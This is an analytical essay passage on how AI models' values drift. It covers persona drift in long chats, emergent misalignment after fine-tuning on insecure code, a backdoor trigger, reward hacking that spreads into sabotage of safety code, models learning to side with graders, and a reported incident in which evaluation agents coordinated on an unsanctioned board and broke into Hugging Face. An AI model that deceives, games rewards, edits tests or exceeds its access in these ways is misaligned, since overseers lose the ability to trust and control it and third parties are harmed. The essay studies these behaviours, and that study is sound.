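A model's character can change gradually over a conversation. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues told chatbots to play a particular character and found that they had noticeably strayed from it within eight rounds. As the conversation got longer, the models gave less weight to the opening instructions. Newer models keep following instructions much better, but the default assistant character can drift too.

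Lu and colleagues, who found the direction in a model's activity that separates the assistant from other characters, used it to track this drift in three open models during long simulated conversations. The models stayed close to the assistant character throughout when the user wanted help with code. They moved away from it when the user confided in them as if in a therapist or pressed them to talk about their own nature. Models that had moved further away were more likely to give harmful replies, and in one case a model went along with a user's growing delusions.

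The researchers then kept activity along this direction within its normal range. This cut harmful replies by about half in tests where users tried to talk the models into playing a dangerous character, with little loss of ability. So the drifting models still had the assistant's values but had stopped speaking as the character that holds them. This weakness is awkward because distressed users are the ones who most need the assistant to stay sensible. A good counsellor may also lose perspective with a distressed client, but she has training and a supervisor to help her regain it.

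### What bad code did to GPT-4o

Further training can damage a model's values much more than a conversation can. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions.

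The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen to bring out the effect, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions fixed in advance. The model wrote that AIs should enslave humans, suggested leading Nazis as dinner guests, and advised a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of misconduct had produced misaligned behavior in many other areas.

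Training on secure code had no such effect, so training on code was not itself the cause. Training on the same insecure code also had no such effect when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also notes this second result in its summary of the work. What the model learned therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

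We would expect this if the persona selection model is right and training selects a character. Suppose the odds that the assistant is an honest professional rather than a saboteur start at 10,000 to 1. The professional would slip a flaw into a stranger's program 0.1% of the time and the saboteur 50% of the time, so each example of such a flaw divides the odds by 500. After one example they are 20 to 1, and after two they are 25 to 1 in favour of the saboteur. But if a teacher asked for the flawed code, both characters would supply it, so the odds don't change. Real training is far less abrupt, since most of the model's answers were still acceptable after thousands of examples.

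*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead interprets the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training. One result from Betley and colleagues fits this less well. Their model, fine-tuned on insecure code, still refused most harmful requests. A model fine-tuned to comply with such requests complied more often, but showed much less ill will in ordinary conversation. Losing a safeguard and acquiring a bad character therefore seem to be partly separate.

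Later work suggested that the effect was more general. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sport. Researchers at OpenAI found an internal feature that strengthened as models became misaligned. It was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the models had learned it from their training corpus. Fine-tuning on just a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

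In November 2025, Anthropic reported that training could cause wider misconduct even if nobody chose bad examples. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also became more deceptive on other tasks, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared.

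The links between traits that help when developers reward honesty also mean that a fault in one part of the training can damage a model's whole character. People can have a bad habit at work for years and still be decent at home. A programmer who writes careless code for a month may get worse at the job, but she doesn't usually come to admire Hitler. Such a fault in a model can also be hard to detect, as Betley and colleagues showed by training a version that gave misaligned answers about half the time when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and almost never without it.

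### Learning to side with the grader

Reinforcement learning can change what a model aims at even when nobody trains it on misconduct. A model that always does what its developers want behaves the same as one that always does what its grader rewards, as long as the developers and the grader agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two kinds of model. They studied copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained only for capability, with no safety training.

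The researchers trained two versions of each copy on invented documents, such as news articles and staff memos. In one version's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. These preferences concerned matters of style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers gave graders and users opposing preferences because a model that learns only what its grader likes may assume that users like it too. The documents described only who liked what, never how an AI behaved, so the models had no conduct to imitate. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party, and the method correctly identified that party.

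On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the copies sided with the grader more as the run went on. When the conflict was between other parties, such as users and the company's leaders, their choices changed little. The researchers then tested a moral choice, in which a model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

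| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues measure such gaps in log-odds, because a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move:

gap = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂))

The figures in the table give a gap of about 0.7 for the early copy and 4.2 for the late one. In both versions of the early copy, the documents cut promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they all brought honesty to mind. The late copy broke promises about as often as before unless it believed that the grader wanted honesty. Reading about honesty therefore seems to have improved the model's conduct early in the run no matter who was supposed to value honesty, but later only when the model believed the grader did.

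The copies differed from the released o3, which had safety training, and the trend was stronger on some sets of tasks than on others. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. That was a course project on a much less capable model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this result.

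### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training a model on a wider range of tasks may not prevent this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) presents a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more variety favours strategies that work on every task, including seeking reward.

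Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 exercises. If they are all of one kind, the model can practice a trick that suits that kind 1,000 times. If they are spread across 100 kinds, it can practice each trick only about ten times, but it can still practice working out what the grader checks 1,000 times, because that habit is useful in every exercise. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a simpler mathematical model, reached a similar result. The less inclined a model was to seek reward at the start, the more variety it took before reward-seeking became dominant, but enough variety could make up for a very low starting point.

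The simpler model assumes that thinking about reward helps on average and that this skill carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Either assumption could be false. A commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. By the same reasoning, varied training should strengthen honesty if honest work scores well on every kind of task, but it would strengthen the appearance of honesty if graders often miss lies.

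### Whether competence erodes decency

Byrnes made a broader prediction in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He expects training on problems with checkable answers to wear away the niceness that models get from text, because such training selects for success by any means. In his account, models lose some decency for each gain in competence. Developers can reduce that loss, for instance by fixing exercises that a model can pass by cheating, but Byrnes doubts that they can eliminate it. He based his prediction partly on theory and partly on reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated more.

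Developers have since greatly expanded this training. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), reinforcement learning now uses more computation than pretraining on balance, though much of it goes into generating attempts. Lambert's example is Beam, which its developer pretrained on 6,144 chips for under four weeks. The developer then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks, using at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

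There is also evidence that good starting values can last. When Kutasov and colleagues put models through reinforcement learning, those that had first learned from documents about Claude's constitution kept their lead. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the models gave up no reward by behaving decently. OpenAI's experiment with documents about good and bad AIs is a closer test of Byrnes's prediction, because its later training rewarded only skill. The advantage from the good documents mostly faded, as Byrnes predicted, but the models' conduct improved in most of the conversational tests, which he would not expect.

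The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It found that a model's conduct before reinforcement learning does predict its conduct afterwards, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically in between. Adding how well the reward function treats each behaviour gave better predictions. For each batch of attempts,

change in a behaviour's weight = c × share of attempts that show it × its average advantage

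Here c is a constant of the training method, the weight is on a logarithmic scale, and the advantage is how much higher attempts with the behaviour score than other attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent explains its work clearly in 20% of its attempts, with an advantage of 0.1, and secretly edits a failing test in 2%, with an advantage of 1. Frequency times advantage is 0.02 for both, so at first the two behaviours grow equally fast. A behaviour grows faster as it becomes more common, which Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls a rich-get-richer dynamic.

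On this account, inherited decency lasts if it is common at the start and the reward doesn't count against it. Good pretraining helps because if a model almost never cheats, training has little cheating to reinforce. But a rare vice can still spread if its reward is large enough, so Byrnes is probably right about any training in which cheating is rewarded. How often that happens depends on the quality of the exercises, which developers partly control, and nothing in the formula makes the erosion inevitable.

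### Over long work

An agent that works for hours makes many decisions. If it behaves well in 99.9% of them and the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A rate that looks excellent in a single-question test may therefore be quite poor for an agent that works all day.

In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested how long agents keep to a goal while their surroundings push them towards a different one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model they tested drifted to some degree. As the record of past actions grew, the agents became more likely to continue whatever pattern it contained, as people do when they get into a habit.

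In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and published its account in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers.

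That motive resembles what Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, though one incident can't show that the same training produced it. The agents could presumably have explained why breaking into another company's computers is wrong, but this didn't stop most of them. Their lapses weren't independent, because they shared a message board. Once some had joined the attack, the others were working alongside agents that treated it as normal. About 500 agents that used the board didn't take part, and it would be useful to know whether they objected or were just busy with something else.

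### Whether a model can inherit the ability to grow

Values that never change aren't mature, yet all these tests count change as failure. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Some of that change came from younger generations replacing older ones, but many people changed their minds. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, predicted that such marriages would fail, and if its values were perfectly stable, it would always predict this.

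Byrnes doubts that models learn from text how people change. In the comments on his post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he gives the example of Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. He thinks a model can imitate Joe before and after that month, but can't imitate how Joe learns well enough to apply the process to a subject outside its training text. In his view, a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who studied category theory would learn the subject and the usual misconceptions, but not the general process of making sense of something new.

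Byrnes's argument is about knowledge, but it also applies to values. Joe may think at 25 that his father was simply a cold man, then decide at 40, with a tired child of his own, that his father was doing his best. The training data contains plenty of writing by sons of both ages, so a model can produce either opinion on request. But that doesn't mean a model with the first opinion would ever arrive at the second by itself.

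Text does record some of the process. The woman in the forum thread changed her mind about the wedding while people argued with her, and memoirs often explain how the writer's views changed. Models can also revise an answer when they meet a good objection, and they have made mathematical discoveries, which counts against any simple version of Byrnes's claim. But a model can find a proof without being lastingly changed by it, whereas Joe's month of study changes him.

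A model could change in the same way if developers let it keep adjusting its internal connections as it worked. Byrnes thinks this would put its inherited values at risk. The model would need a way to select which new ideas to keep, or its errors would accumulate. He argues that any such method amounts to a goal, and that as the model keeps learning by that standard, the niceness it got from pretraining will be diluted away. In *Foom & Doom 2* he concludes that even an AI with good intentions at one moment becomes a different AI as it runs.

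A commenter on the later post thought models would more likely than not stay nice, because developers could keep training the model's character alongside everything else and the model could check changes to itself against its existing values. The commenter also said that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values, and that people tend to notice when pursuing a smaller goal has led them away from what they care about.

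This is a fair description of how a decent person grows, but self-checking has a weakness. An accountant who has slowly come to accept small lies will check her conduct against standards that already allow them. People partly escape this problem because their friends and families notice the change and object. A model that learned continuously would need similar checks from people or other models whose values had not shifted in the same direction.

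It would also need to tell growth from corruption, since both change values. The Bennington women became more liberal while hearing arguments they could dispute. GPT-4o began writing that AIs should enslave people after being fine-tuned on insecure code, which contains no argument for that. A change is more likely to be growth if the person or model can give reasons for it that also persuade others who don't stand to gain. This test is imperfect because people and models can both give reasons for almost anything.

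Developed values seem to include some ability to revise them in this way, and a model that inherited only adults' current opinions would lack it. Researchers could test for this ability by giving talkie the news, court cases and memoirs of the decades after 1930, one year at a time, and asking it about interracial marriage after each year. If it changed its answer only after most writers in the new text approved of such marriages, it would have picked up the next generation's opinion without learning to correct its own.
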